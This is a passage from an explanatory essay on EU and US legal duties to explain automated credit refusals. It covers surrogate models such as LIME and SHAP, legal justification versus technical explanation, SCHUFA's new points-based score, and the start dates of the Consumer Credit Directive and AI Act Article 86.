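The CJEU requires an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The Court did not decide whether an explanation from a surrogate model meets this requirement, and neither did Austria's Supreme Administrative Court or Germany's Federal Court of Justice in their 2026 judgments.

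The argument against surrogates is that they can misrepresent how a decision was made. Suppose a bank uses an opaque model to refuse an applicant, then explains the refusal with a surrogate fitted later to imitate that model. If the surrogate gives weight to the applicant's visit to a debt adviser, which the model ignores, the bank's letter would describe a procedure it did not apply. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) examined several areas of European law and found that each requires different properties of an explanation. They concluded that existing methods don't fully meet these requirements, particularly on correctness.

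In the same judgment, however, the Court rejected both a complex formula and a description of every step as too hard to follow, so any acceptable account of a large model must simplify it. The phrase "procedure and principles" also suggests something more general than arithmetic, and the Court was willing to consider statements about how the result varies with the data, which describe a model's behaviour but not its steps. A lender could argue that a surrogate that closely matches the original model for cases like the applicant's gives the same kind of information more briefly.

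The argument for surrogates shows that a letter may leave things out, but it doesn't justify including something false, such as telling an applicant that her adviser visit counted against her when it didn't. A bank can use LIME to find candidate reasons, then run the model to check each statement before sending it. Once checked, the statement no longer depends on the surrogate. Putting surrogate coefficients in a letter without checking them is much harder to defend, and the bank risks a court reading "actually applied" strictly.

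Shapley values calculated by breaking the correlations between inputs come from running the lender's own model, so the lender can truthfully say that they describe it. But they may give the applicant little information about what would have changed her result. This objection bears more on whether the information is "meaningful" than on whether it describes the model.

### Explaining the calculation or justifying the refusal

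Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that technical explanations are the wrong thing to send to consumers. Developers built these methods to improve models, and even lawyers who saw the output in earlier experiments were unsure how to interpret it. A bank that sends an applicant a list of weights may formally comply with the law without giving her anything she can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

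Górski's alternative relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument connecting them, but doesn't have to describe the brain activity that produced the decision. The judge also can't simply reply that an expert witness said so. A bank that uses a credit score should likewise have to give the facts of the case, the legal and contractual provisions it relied on, and the reasoning that leads from these to a refusal.

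This would improve all four letters, because none of them gives a reason why a short stay at an address should count. A bank that tried to write one down might find that it has no good reason. But a justification is easier to invent than an explanation. An appeal court that rejects a judge's reasons can overturn the judgment, whereas if an applicant refutes a bank's justification, the model will still produce 0.60, because the justification played no part in the calculation. Górski suggests that language models could draft justifications, supported by logical rules to limit false statements. These drafts would be persuasive, which is dangerous when the justification played no part in the decision.

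The bank should therefore state which inputs the model used and how, as the CJEU requires, and then defend their use. For the short stay, this means stating that the stay added 0.20, then giving evidence about borrowers and arguing that counting the stay is fair.

*An Uninterpretable Right*, a conference paper, takes a more pessimistic view, arguing that rights to an explanation are reassuring but misleading because legal and machine reasoning don't match. This is a fair warning about large networks, but it applies much less to a point score or a short rule, because a lawyer can dispute each step. The strength of the objection therefore depends on the model the bank chose.

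### Ranking explanation methods by legal requirement

In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten explanation methods to find which best fit the EU's AI Act. They scored each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, and weighted each property by how strongly the Act seems to require it. For Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions, the overall score is the average of three parts. The table shows the calculation for four of the methods, using the published ratings.

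| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP leads because Sovrano and colleagues give exact Shapley values full marks for faithfulness, reasoning that they credit every input that matters and no others. But exact Shapley values can give zero to the input that settled the decision, and the version that keeps correlations credits the unused adviser visit. If both faithfulness ratings fell from 5 to 3, SHAP's overall score would drop to 0.67, just behind Anchors.

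Sovrano and colleagues checked that moderate changes to the legal weights did not alter the rankings, but that check doesn't cover the ratings. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers revised every one after reviewing the literature. They state that the scores are not proof of compliance. A lender should treat LIME's low score as a reasonable warning but should not cite SHAP's high score in its own defence.

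### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA's replacement score uses twelve criteria with published points, the same form as the seizure score that neurologists add up by hand. If a person can look up the points for each criterion and add them, the calculation explains the score, so she doesn't need a surrogate and most of the preceding discussion no longer applies. She can also see how many points she lost because of an incorrect entry. This would provide much of what the Federal Court of Justice found missing from SCHUFA's 2023 letter.

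The points explain only SCHUFA's score. A bank may combine the score with its own data and apply a threshold that the applicant never sees, so she may know her exact score and still not know why the bank refused her. Publishing the points also doesn't show that they are justified.

Until the changeover is complete, a refusal may be based on either the old model or the new one. Anyone seeking an explanation should ask which score the company received, because the points for the new score can't explain a decision based on the old one. An independent team would need to compare both scores on the same borrowers to judge the change. The result would matter well beyond Germany because it would be a large test of how much accuracy a lender gives up by using a model people can understand.

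### Other laws and their dates

The same refusal can trigger duties under several laws, which differ in when they apply and what they demand.

| Law | When it applies | What the applicant is owed | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data | On request, a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing, a chance to give her view, and a review | 20 November 2026 |
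| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A decision with serious effects rests on the output of a listed high-risk AI system | On request, an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | 2 August 2026 on paper, probably 2 December 2027 for credit |
| US credit rules | A lender refuses credit | The specific principal reasons | Already in force |

The Consumer Credit Directive has the lowest threshold of the European rules. The GDPR's right depends on a decision based solely on automated processing, but the directive's applies if automated processing played any part, as Górski notes. So a bank can't avoid the duty by having an officer approve each refusal. The directive also limits what a lender may consider to necessary and proportionate information about income, expenses and "other financial and economic circumstances". An applicant could argue that time at an address is none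 of these, which may be a stronger challenge than one based on the explanation itself.

The AI Act lists credit scoring as high-risk. In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) explain that lawmakers deliberately made Article 86 wider than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. They think Article 86 covers any use of a system's output that is likely to influence the result substantially, even if a person makes the final decision. The Act's recital is narrower and refers to decisions based mainly on the output.

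The start date of Article 86 is unclear for credit scoring because of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026. According to the text on EUR-Lex, they postponed the main obligations for systems like credit scoring to 2 December 2027 but did not mention Article 86, which falls under the general start date of 2 August 2026. The later date seems the better reading because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk are among those postponed, although someone could argue that the right already applies. The amended Act also exempts systems already in use before the postponed date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, so a bank that leaves an old model alone might never owe an explanation under Article 86. It is unclear whether retraining the model counts as a significant change in design, and the answer could be costly.

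Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive applies instead in credit scoring. If so, Article 86 will matter more outside credit scoring, for instance to a job applicant whose recruiter read an AI ranking before deciding.

American lenders have to act without being asked, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. In May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circular advising on this rule, but the rule still applies. The rule's commentary still requires lenders to give the factors they actually used, and advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. For the loan applicant, "length of residence, recent missed payment, high debt" would probably be enough, since the lender doesn't have to describe how a factor counted against her. The same list would probably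 not be enough in Europe, where the CJEU requires the controller to explain how it used her data. US state law can add duties, and lenders with applicants in Colorado also need to check the law passed there in 2026.
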